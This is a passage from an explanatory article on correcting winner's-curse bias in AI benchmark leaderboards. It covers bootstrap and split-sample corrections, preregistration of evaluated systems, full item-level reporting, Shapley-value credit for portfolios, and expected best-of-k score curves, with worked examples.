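The correction leaves a clear winner's score unchanged, but it subtracts 11 points from a system that wins by one item, which is too much for the estimate to be useful. For an exact tie, it gives no finite estimate. The confidence intervals also become extremely wide when the margin is this small.

Andrews and colleagues therefore recommend a hybrid. They first build intervals wide enough to contain all the candidates' true scores at once with high probability. They then apply the conditional method but rule out values outside the winner's interval. The guarantee then holds only on average over the possible winners, not for each particular winner.

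The difference was large in their study of neighbourhoods. The uncorrected estimates implied that moving to a selected neighbourhood would raise a child's adult income by 12.25 percentile points on average, with an average interval width of 1.13 points. The hybrid estimates averaged 10.27 points, with an average width of 3.58, and the purely conditional estimates averaged 8.19 points, with an average width of 21.46.

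Correction can also show that the winner's curse alone doesn't explain a failed replication. The best site in the job-training trial raised earnings by more than $6,500 over two years, but earnings fell by $1,135 when the US government tried to copy its programme at 12 other sites. The corrected estimates for the original site were close to the uncorrected one.

These methods assume roughly normal scores with known standard errors. Systems tested on the same items also have correlated errors, which the simple formula above ignores. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) offers a method that allows any dependence between candidates. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that adds randomisation, and lists the top models on leaderboards among the method's uses.

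### Resampling the leaderboard

Xu and colleagues designed their correction for leaderboards of language models. It uses the full record of which system solved which of the $N$ items, and works as follows:

1. Draw $m$ items at random with replacement, where $m$ is smaller than $N$, and keep every system's result on each of them. The default is $m = N^{0.9}$, or 268 items out of 500.
2. Rank the systems again by their scores on the drawn items.
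3. Take the system that now comes first, and subtract its original score on all $N$ items from its score on the drawn items.
4. Repeat this thousands of times, average the differences, and multiply by $\sqrt{m/N}$.
5. Subtract the result from the leader's published score.

With $W_b$ for the winner of resample $b$ and $s^{(b)}$ for scores in that resample, the correction from $B$ resamples is

$$\hat b = \sqrt{\frac{m}{N}}\;\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\left(s^{(b)}_{W_b} - s_{W_b}\right)$$

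The full benchmark stands in for the unlimited supply of items, so each system's original score serves as its true score. Keeping all the results on an item together preserves the systems' tendency to fail on the same items. The factor $\sqrt{m/N}$ is needed because chance errors are larger on fewer items.

The ordinary bootstrap, which draws $N$ items with replacement, underestimates the selection bias when systems are equally good. One of two equal systems will usually be ahead by luck, and because the resamples are drawn from the same data, that system wins too many of them. Collecting more items doesn't help, because the lucky lead and the noise in the resamples shrink at the same rate. Drawing fewer items per resample makes the noise larger relative to the lead, so each system wins closer to half of the resamples.

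For two equal systems with normal errors, the size of this effect is easy to calculate. If the observed gap between them is $d$ standard errors of the gap, the estimated bias is proportional to $\varphi(d\sqrt{m/N})$, whereas the true bias is proportional to $\varphi(0)$. Averaging over the possible gaps shows that the method finds a fraction

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+m/N}}$$

of the bias. That is 71% for the ordinary bootstrap and 81% for 268 items out of 500. Xu and colleagues simulated two models half a point apart on 500 items, and the correction reduced the average bias from 1.23 points to 0.22, which is a reduction of 82%.

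No general rule gives the best $m$, the number of items per resample. A smaller $m$ would capture more of the bias when the models are tied, but would overcorrect when one is really better. When the two simulated models were 10 points apart, the true bias was only 0.008 points, but the default correction subtracted 0.18 points, and a correction with 41 items per resample subtracted about 0.8.

### Results on 14 benchmarks

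On SWE-bench Verified, the correction lowers the score of the two systems tied for first place from 79.2% to 78.3%. This 0.9-point reduction is the average of the corrections for first and second place. The correction for first place alone is 1.12 points.

The same resamples show how uncertain the ranking is. The top two systems came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of resamples, and the third in 26.4%. For each system, Xu and colleagues found the range that covers the middle 80% of its ranks. They then grouped the systems into tiers so that all the ranges in a tier share at least one rank. The top tier contains 13 of the 173 systems, or 29 if the ranges cover 99%.

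The table gives some of the other results. Scores are in per cent.

| Benchmark | Items | Systems | Leader's score | Corrected score | Systems in top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench v2 (user requests) | 988 | 63 | 79.81 | 79.71 | 2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (instructions) | 805 | 208 | 77.83 | 77.29 | 3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.67 | 71.17 | 9 |
| τ²-Bench, airline part | 50 | 7 | 69.00 | 65.93 | 5 |
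| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.78 | 82.93 | 19 |

Twelve of the 14 benchmarks had more than one system in the top tier.

To test the correction, Xu and colleagues ranked the systems on a random half of the items, corrected the leader's score, and compared it with the same system's score on the other half. Over 200 splits of each benchmark, the average error fell from 2.38 points to 0.73. The correction worked well on SWE-bench Verified, where the error fell from 1.96 points to 0.18. It did worse on the smallest benchmarks. On LiveBench's 50 instruction-following items, the corrected score was still 3.2 points too high, and on the airline part of τ²-Bench it was 1.6 points too low.

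Xu and colleagues also compared several corrections on 100 simulated benchmarks resembling SWE-bench Verified, where they knew the true scores. The results below are for the top-ranked system, in percentage points.

| Correction | Average error | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 | 1.97 |
| Bootstrap with fewer items | 0.21 | 1.55 |
| Ordinary bootstrap | 0.46 | 1.62 |
| Shrinkage | 1.10 | 1.75 |
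| Average of 200 half-splits | 0.06 | 1.64 |

The last method keeps the winner from the full benchmark, so the choice isn't made less reliable by using only half of the data. To estimate the bias, it measures how far the winner on one half falls on the other half, averages this drop over many splits, and multiplies by $\sqrt{1/2}$ because each half has fewer items than the full benchmark. This removed nearly all the bias. Shrinkage removed only 22%, probably because the 173 systems differ so widely that the method treated little of the overall variation in scores as noise, even though the leaders were close together.

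None of the corrections made a single score very precise. The bootstrap removed about 85% of the average error but only about 20% of the root mean squared error, because most of what remained was ordinary sampling noise.

The best method also depends on the purpose. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) simulated experiments with two treatments and at most 100 participants. Cross-fitting gave the least biased estimates when the treatments were equally good, but the uncorrected score was best when they differed greatly. For choosing a treatment, they recommend the uncorrected scores from all the data. A researcher can therefore choose the winner using all the items and still report a corrected score for it.

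The bootstrap treats items as independent draws from a wider collection, but the 500 items in SWE-bench Verified come from only 12 software projects. When Xu and colleagues let all the items from a project vary together, the correction for first place stayed almost the same, at 1.16 points, but the top tier shrank from 13 systems to four. They also used one recorded result per item, so their correction doesn't cover variation between runs.

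SWE-bench Verified has since stopped being a useful test of leading models. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI gave two reasons in February 2026: models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. The bootstrap can't correct for either fault, since resampling the same items reproduces both.

### Correcting per-task maxima

When a researcher reports the best system on each task, each maximum needs its own correction. If $\hat b_t$ is the correction for task $t$, the corrected average is

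$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \left(\max_j s_{jt} - \hat b_t\right)$$

Three parts of LiveBench, a collection of varied questions, show how much this can matter. Xu and colleagues had results for 81 models from April 2025. The last two rows weight each part by its number of items so they are comparable.

| | Items | Highest score | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 128 | 86.72% | 85.61% |
| Language | 140 | 69.81% | 67.91% |
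| Instruction following | 50 | 86.78% | 82.93% |
| Average of the three maxima | 318 | 79.28% | 77.40% |
| Single best model | 318 | 77.56% | 77.44% |

Choosing the best model for each part seems to gain 1.7 points over the single best model, but the gain disappears after correction. The corrected maxima average slightly less than the single best model's score, which could not happen with the true maxima. One reason is that the bootstrap estimates the true score of the model that won each part, and that model may not actually be the best one for the part. The corrections are also imprecise, so a small real gain is still possible, but these data provide no good evidence for it.

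Correcting only the final average would have missed nearly all of this. The single best model's correction is 0.12 points, and subtracting it from 79.28% leaves 79.16%. Averaging over more tasks doesn't solve the problem either. Random errors in the separate corrections tend to cancel, but if each correction leaves a fifth of the bias, so does their average.

If each task has enough items, splitting them is simpler. In the earlier example of ten equal learners on 20 tasks, the per-task maxima averaged about 77.1%. If the researcher chose a learner for each task on 50 items and scored it on the other 50, the average would be 70%, the learners' true accuracy.

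Intervals also need adjusting for the number of tasks. If 20 separate 95% intervals miss their targets independently, at least one will miss 64% of the time. *Inference on Multiple Winners with Applications to Microcredit and Economic Mobility* (Petrou-Zeniou and Shaikh, 2024) develops methods for covering several selected winners at once.

### Missing attempts and composite scores

Every correction based on existing scores needs the losing systems' scores. Shrinkage uses their spread, the conditional method uses the runner-up's score, and the bootstrap reranks all the systems. These corrections therefore cannot account for the undisclosed variants discussed earlier.

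A test on fresh items can give an unbiased score for the variant a company published, even if nobody outside the company knows how many others it tried. But the test can't reveal the other variants' scores or show how typical the published one was. If the company runs several variants on the fresh items and again publishes the best result, that score will be biased too.

No correction can make a composite score represent a single system, because corrections remove the gain from luck but not the real gain from using the best learner for each task. For the two specialists described earlier, perfectly corrected per-task maxima would still average 80%, although each learner averages 70%.

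## Naming the system in advance and reporting every system

Researchers who name one system before testing it don't need to correct its score for selection, because they don't choose among test scores. If they also publish the results of every other system they ran, readers can see the highest score and estimate how much of it was luck.

### Why the score is unbiased

A pre-specified system is one that researchers fix in writing, either by name or by a rule for choosing it, before they see any test scores. If they name system $j$, its luck on the test can't have influenced the choice, so $E[s_j] = \mu_j$. The score is still uncertain, since a result of 80% on 500 items has a 95% interval of about 76.5% to 83.5%. The named system also may not be the best one available.

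Fixing a rule for choosing the system in advance works as well as naming the system. The researchers may try as many systems as they like on development data, provided they draw the test items separately. The number of candidates then adds no selection bias, just as when researchers choose on one half of the items and score on the other. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) suggests registering the selection method or tuning algorithm in advance, which suits machine learning because researchers seldom know before training which settings will work.

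### What to write down

A model's name is not enough to define a system. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) provides a registration template for experiments with language models. The table below adapts that template and adds tools and budget, which matter for tests of agents.

| Choice | What to fix |
|---|---|
| Model version | The exact identifier, or a rule that an outsider could apply to any new release |
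| Prompt and sampling | The full text, the randomness settings, the output limit, and whether items go in singly or in batches |
| Tools | The software around the model and what it may access |
| Budget | Attempts per item, and limits on time, tokens or money |
| Exclusions | What counts as an invalid output, how many reruns it gets, and when to discard a model |
| Scoring | The formula, the grader and the statistical test |

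Exclusion rules can change a finding. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of harmful omissions in medical answers, registered a plan to exclude empty outputs and average the scores for each scenario. It instead analysed individual responses and gave GPT-5.2's empty outputs a harm score of 4. Under the registered rule, five of the six models pass the test of the paper's first hypothesis and GPT-5.2 does not, with a p-value of 0.08. Readers know this because the paper lists each deviation beside the original plan.

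The choice of metric can matter even more. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier work on predicting how often people will share a social media post. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least ten shares can be almost 100% accurate, because few posts get that many. A model that predicts the number of shares explains only about 35% of the variation. Researchers who tried both could publish only the first and present it as a success.

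Some evaluators now enforce the plan with software. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), the researchers locked the prompts, pass criteria and judging scripts before collecting data, and their program stopped if a model returned an identifier that differed from the registered one. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) was stricter. Its preregistration fixed even the graphics card and driver, and after one recorded deviation the researchers downgraded every claim in that study to "descriptive only".

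### Scoring a selector as one system

A selector can be a pre-specified system too. The researchers train it on development data, freeze it, and let it choose a system for each test item. If $g(i)$ is the system it picks for item $i$, its score on $N$ items is

$$s_g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i Y_{g(i),i}$$

This gives the selector its own row in the score matrix. Its score is unbiased for the same reason as any other pre-specified score, and someone who installs the selector can expect to get that score.

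The comparison can still go wrong if the researchers choose the baseline on the test data. The selection competitions described earlier measure how much of the gap between the single best and virtual best solvers a selector closes. With $m$ for average cost, such as running time,

$$\text{closed gap} = \frac{m_{\text{single best}} - m_{\text{selector}}}{m_{\text{single best}} - m_{\text{virtual best}}}$$

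Amadini, Gabbrielli and colleagues (2022), in *On the evaluation of (meta-)solver approaches*, point out that definitions of the single best solver often leave out which data determine it. The organisers of the 2015 competition used the training and test instances together. In 2017 they first used the test instances, then amended the results to use the training instances. The amended version is fairer, because a baseline chosen on the test data benefits from luck on those data, and the selector can't.

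The closed gap also has no lower limit. On one set of travelling-salesman problems, the single best solver solved 99.65% of the instances that the virtual best solver did, so the denominator was tiny. A selector based on random forests scored −19.2 there while still solving more than 90% of the instances. Over 15 sets of problems, this selector came last of six by closed gap. It came first under the points system of the MiniZinc Challenge, a solver competition whose scoring rewards small differences in speed. ASAP came first by closed gap and last on points, so anyone who chose the metric after seeing the results could have declared either selector the winner.

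### Competitions, trials and evaluators

A competition can enforce pre-specification by keeping the test answers secret and scoring one final submission per team. Each team's score is then unbiased, but the winning score is still biased upward because it is the highest of many (the winner's curse). The organisers of the selection competition used ten-fold cross-validation in 2015 but a single training-test split of each dataset in 2017, which they acknowledged might reward a selector that was lucky on that split. According to Defense One (2026), a newer NIST programme also uses withheld test data for image analysis tasks, and scores all developers' models with common metrics.

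Machine-learning conferences have tried a more demanding version, in which reviewers accept or reject a paper before anyone has run the experiments. A small trial took place at a computer vision conference in 2019, and Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues published 23 papers from a second trial in *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*. Albanie, Henriques and colleagues announced a third for 2021 in *The pre-registration workshop*, hoping that researchers would report negative results, which conferences seldom reward. A score can be unbiased without peer review of the plan, though. Hofman and colleagues note that a time-stamped document is enough.

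Preregistration appears to be rare outside these trials. *Reproducibility* (2025) states that AI research venues did not require it. Manifund's *PRML tamper evident pre commitment for AI evaluation claims*, a funding appeal from the developer of a registration format, cites a survey of 635 benchmarks in which 0.0% had the preregistration field filled in. An empty field doesn't prove that nobody registered a plan, and the developer has an interest in the low figure, but it seems unlikely that the practice is common.

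*Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of what language models say about their own behaviour, fixed every setting on development data, recorded 13 expected outcomes with numerical ranges, and then scored the test data once. Nine outcomes fell within the registered ranges and four did not. Readers could not have known which four would fail from the development results alone.

### "The named system will be out of date"

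In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited published evaluations of language models. In the median paper, the models tested were 10.45 points behind the best public model of the time on Epoch AI's capabilities index, about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. They had to estimate most of the test dates, and among the 746 papers that gave a date, the median gap was 3.52 points. The estimated dates may explain part of the difference, but authors who report dates may also choose newer models.

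Researchers can pre-specify without making this worse by registering a rule instead of a model. One such rule is to test whichever model ranks highest on a named index on the day testing starts. Thomas and colleagues instead commit to the first eligible model released after registration. For the four developers they followed, someone registering on a random day would have waited a median of 10.3 days for such a model.

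A poor setup is a harder problem, because even an unbiased score for a badly prompted model is a poor guide to what the model can do. In the audit, only 21.2% of the full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was switched on. The remedy is to tune the setup on development items before freezing it, and to publish it so that critics can judge whether it was a serious attempt. Even then, the result describes one system, yet Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general.

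### "Exploration is valuable"

A plan fixed too early could prevent exploration, which produces most new ideas. Hofman and colleagues therefore propose registering a study in two phases. Before training, researchers record the question, the data, the metrics and the baselines. They then explore freely on the training and validation data. Before testing, they record the final model and any changes to the first plan.

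Hofman and colleagues tried this with six PhD students, who had 90 minutes to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. Some students struggled to commit to details. One registered a plan to fill in missing values with the average, and kept to it even after deciding that the most common value would be better. The student could have switched, because the second form has a field for such changes.

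In interviews afterwards, three of the six said that if the test score were disappointing, they would go back to the test data, for example by changing settings and testing again. Doing so turns the test data into development data. The trial was small and had no control group, so it can't show how often registration changes behaviour, but it suggests that a form alone won't prevent reuse of the test set.

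Researchers can still explore the test results if they disclose that they did so. A surprising pattern found this way can justify a new registered test, but it is not yet a confirmed finding.

### "A registration can be written after the fact"

A time stamp proves when a document existed, but not whether someone had already run the experiment. Some researchers disclose earlier runs. The registration for one experiment in *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) lists three training runs from before the plan was frozen and ten added afterwards, but readers have to trust that there were no others.

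Committing to an unreleased model closes this gap, since nobody outside its developer can test it beforehand. Thomas and colleagues checked the idea on two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, and the researchers assumed none were. In the other, models judged which of two consecutive days of food had fewer calories, and should have picked the later day about half the time. The researchers tried 11 prompts and settings on each of 20 models and counted a false finding if the model labelled at least 3% of reviews "AI" or picked the later day at least 53% of the time.

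| | Reviews | Food |
|---|---|---|
| False findings on one model | 23 | 44 |
| Disappeared on the next model | 17 (74%) | 32 (73%) |
| Share of all usable results that were false findings | 12% | 24% |
| Share of false findings that recurred on the next model | 26% | 27% |

The last two rows, calculated from the published scores, suggest that false findings had different causes in the two tasks. In the food task, a setting that had produced a false finding was hardly more likely than any other to produce one on the next model, so most of those findings were probably due to chance, and fresh data would also have removed them. In the review task, false findings recurred at about twice the base rate, so some prompts led different models to the same error.

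The food threshold was also lenient, since a model guessing at random on 100 pairs would reach 53% about 31% of the time. Registering a setting in advance removes the advantage of picking a lucky one, but it doesn't correct a lenient threshold. With a threshold of 59%, which Thomas and colleagues give for the usual 5% significance level, far fewer false findings would have passed.

They also followed their own protocol. They registered the experiment on 25 March 2026, six days before the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out. Of the seven settings that had produced false findings on the previous model, one did so again on Grok 4.20.

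### What the full score matrix shows

Publishing every system's results lets readers answer their own questions, rather than only the one question about one system that a pre-specified score addresses. In *PREP-Eval*, a proposed protocol for planning and reporting AI evaluations, Carro, Burnell and colleagues complain that developers disclose very little in their documents about whether a model was also tested on benchmarks they left out.

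Readers can identify the single best system and the per-task maxima from the averages. They need the item-by-item record to compute the per-item oracle and the overlap between systems. If that record includes repeated runs, they can also estimate headroom by splitting the runs, as described earlier.

The per-item record also makes comparisons more precise. Suppose two systems score 80% and 76% on the same 500 items. If they disagree on 40 items, the first is right on 30 of them and the second on 10, and the difference is about 3.2 standard errors. If they disagree on 150 items, the split is 85 to 65, and the difference is about 1.6 standard errors. A reader who has only the averages can't tell whether the lead is significant.

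A useful publication therefore includes:

- an anonymous identifier for each item, with every system's result on it in each run;
- a separate code for failures such as timeouts, crashes and empty outputs, so that readers can count them as wrong or leave them out;
- the number of runs and an interval for each average;
- every system tested, including abandoned variants, with its settings.

The last entry serves the same purpose as the Arena proposal to ban retracting scores. Publishing results by identifier also lets researchers keep the questions and answers secret, which helps keep the test out of training data. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends that reviewers ask how many configurations the authors tested. Reviewers can get that number from a full matrix if the authors report it honestly.

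### How much each system adds

Readers with the full record can also work out what each system contributes to a portfolio. The obvious measure is its own score, but this gives full credit to two systems that solve the same items. A second measure is marginal contribution, the amount the portfolio would lose without the system. If $v(C)$ is the number of items that at least one system in the set $C$ solves, and $P$ is the whole portfolio, then

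$$\text{marginal contribution of } j = v(P) - v(P \setminus \{j\})$$

This measure has the opposite fault. If a portfolio contains two copies of an important system, removing either one loses nothing, so both score zero.

Fréchette, Kotthoff and colleagues, in *Using the Shapley Value to Analyze Algorithm Portfolios*, propose a measure from game theory. Imagine the systems joining the portfolio one at a time, each getting credit for the items it adds. The Shapley value is a system's average credit over every possible order of joining:

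$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{J!}\sum_{\pi}\big[v(C_\pi \cup \{j\}) - v(C_\pi)\big]$$

Here $\pi$ runs over the $J!$ orders and $C_\pi$ is the set of systems that join before $j$ in order $\pi$. When each item is either solved or not, the sum simplifies. In each order, the first system that can solve an item gets the credit for it, and all the systems that can solve it are equally likely to be first. So if $k$ systems solve an item, each gets $1/k$ of a point.

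An invented portfolio contains A, its copy A2, and B, all tested on the same 100 items. A and A2 both solve 40 items that B fails, all three solve another 30, B alone solves 20, and nobody solves the last 10.

| | Own score | Marginal contribution | Shapley value | Shapley value without A2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 0 | 30 | 55 |
| A2 | 70 | 0 | 30 | |
| B | 50 | 20 | 30 | 35 |

A looks worthless by marginal contribution, although the portfolio would lose 40 items without A and A2. The Shapley values add up to the 90 items the portfolio solves, but copying can still shift credit between learners. Adding A2 raises the pair's combined credit from 55 to 60 and lowers B's from 35 to 30, although the portfolio solves nothing new. A company could enter copies to gain credit, so analysts should merge near-copies first or report credit by family.

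Fréchette and colleagues applied the three measures to SAT competitions. Some of their results are below, rounded, with contributions measured in instances.

| Solver and track | Solved alone | Marginal contribution | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| dimetheus, random, 2014 | 115 | 16 | 32.5 |
| SparrowToRiss, crafted, 2014 | 206 | 0 | 12.5 |
| Riss, crafted, 2014 | 172 | 0 | 6.9 |
| Riss.1, crafted, 2014 | 172 | 0 | 6.9 |
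| minipure, application, 2013 | 156 | 1 | 17.5 |

Riss and Riss.1 had identical scores on all three measures. SparrowToRiss had the highest Shapley value in its track because few other solvers solved the harder instances it solved, although at least one other solver solved each of them. Most surprisingly, minipure ranked third from last by its own score but second by Shapley value.

These values describe the virtual best solver, so a randomised solver that does well on a hard instance by chance receives a large share of the credit for that instance. A high value also doesn't guarantee that a solver is worth adding to a real selector.

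### The best score to expect from k attempts

When the attempts are runs of one method, such as training runs with random settings, researchers can replace the single maximum with a curve showing the expected highest score from $k$ runs. Readers can then compare a team that made 100 runs with one that made ten. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst, 2018) argues for such a measure because practitioners often train several models and keep the best.

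Suppose a team has made $R$ runs and sorts the scores from lowest, $x_{(1)}$, to highest, $x_{(R)}$. One estimate of the expected best of $k$ is the average maximum over every possible set of $k$ different runs:

$$U_k = \sum_{i=1}^{R} x_{(i)}\,\frac{\binom{i}{k} - \binom{i-1}{k}}{\binom{R}{k}}$$

Another draws the $k$ runs with replacement, so the same run can appear twice:

$$V_k = \sum_{i=1}^{R} x_{(i)}\left[\left(\frac{i}{R}\right)^k - \left(\frac{i-1}{R}\right)^k\right]$$

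Five runs scoring 60, 62, 64, 68 and 71 form ten possible pairs. The higher score is 71 in four of them, 68 in three, 64 in two and 62 in one, so the average higher score, $U_2$, is 67.8. The full curves are below.

| $k$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $U_k$ | 65.0 | 67.8 | 69.4 | 70.4 | 71.0 |
| $V_k$ | 65.0 | 67.2 | 68.5 | 69.2 | 69.7 |

$U_k$ is unbiased, but $V_k$ is too low on average because it can draw the same run twice, which adds no new score. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, still recommend $V_k$, which varied less from sample to sample in their simulations and had the smallest average squared error. They also compared two text classifiers using 15 to 30 runs of each, and using $U_k$ led to choosing the worse one more often. That comparison set $k$ equal to the number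 of runs, where $U_k$ is the highest observed score and is least stable. The choice between $U_k$ and $V_k$ matters less when $k$ is well below $R$.

Both formulas assume independent runs from the same distribution. They don't apply when a researcher adjusts each run based on the previous result, and they can't extend the curve beyond $R$ runs.

If the scores come from validation data, the curve also overstates what the chosen model will do on a test. Bajgar and colleagues give a correction for normally distributed scores. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the validation and test scores of different runs, and test scores have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the model with the best validation score has an expected test score of

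$$\mu + \rho\,\sigma\,e_k$$

where $e_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ standard normal draws, as before. With $\sigma$ at 3 points and ten runs, the gain over an average run is 4.6 points if $\rho$ is 1 but only 1.4 if $\rho$ is 0.3. Bajgar and colleagues found correlations close to zero in some of their experiments, and there the extra runs would have bought almost nothing.

### A model report

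Suppose a laboratory tests four systems on three tasks of 200 items each. It developed them on separate data and named system P in advance. The figures are invented, and scores are percentages.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (named in advance) | 71.0 | 64.0 | 57.0 | 64.0 |
| Q | 74.0 | 61.5 | 58.0 | 64.5 |
| R | 69.0 | 67.0 | 52.0 | 62.7 |
| S | 63.0 | 58.5 | 60.5 | 60.7 |
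| Per-task maximum | 74.0 | 67.0 | 60.5 | 67.2 |

The laboratory then tests the three winners, along with P and Q, on 200 new items per task. Its report could read as follows:

> The laboratory registered system P, with its prompt, tools, budget and scoring rules, before testing. P averaged 64.0% (95% interval 60.2% to 67.8%). The laboratory ran four systems on the test, once each, and the table lists them all. System S timed out on six items in task 3, which count as wrong. Excluding them would raise its score on that task from 60.5% to 62.4%. Item-level results for all four systems accompany this report. The highest scores on each task averaged 67.2%, but they came from three different systems, so no single system achieved that average. The best single system, Q, averaged 64.5%. On new items, the winners scored 71.5% (Q, task 1), 66.0% (R, task 2) and 57.5% (S, task 3), an average of 65.0%.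 On the same items, Q averaged 64.0% and P 64.2%. Using each task's winner instead of Q throughout gains an estimated 1.0 point (95% interval −2.6 to 4.6).

The interval for the gain assumes that the systems disagree on 30% of the items in tasks 2 and 3. Readers could check this assumption from the item-level results. The winners' average score fell by 2.2 points on new items, which is about the excess the earlier formula gives for four equally good systems whose errors have a correlation of 0.6.

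A reader who saw only the 67.2% would have thought the laboratory's best system was about three points better than it is. The new items don't show whether switching systems between tasks helps at all, and the laboratory would need several times as many items to confirm a gain of one point.
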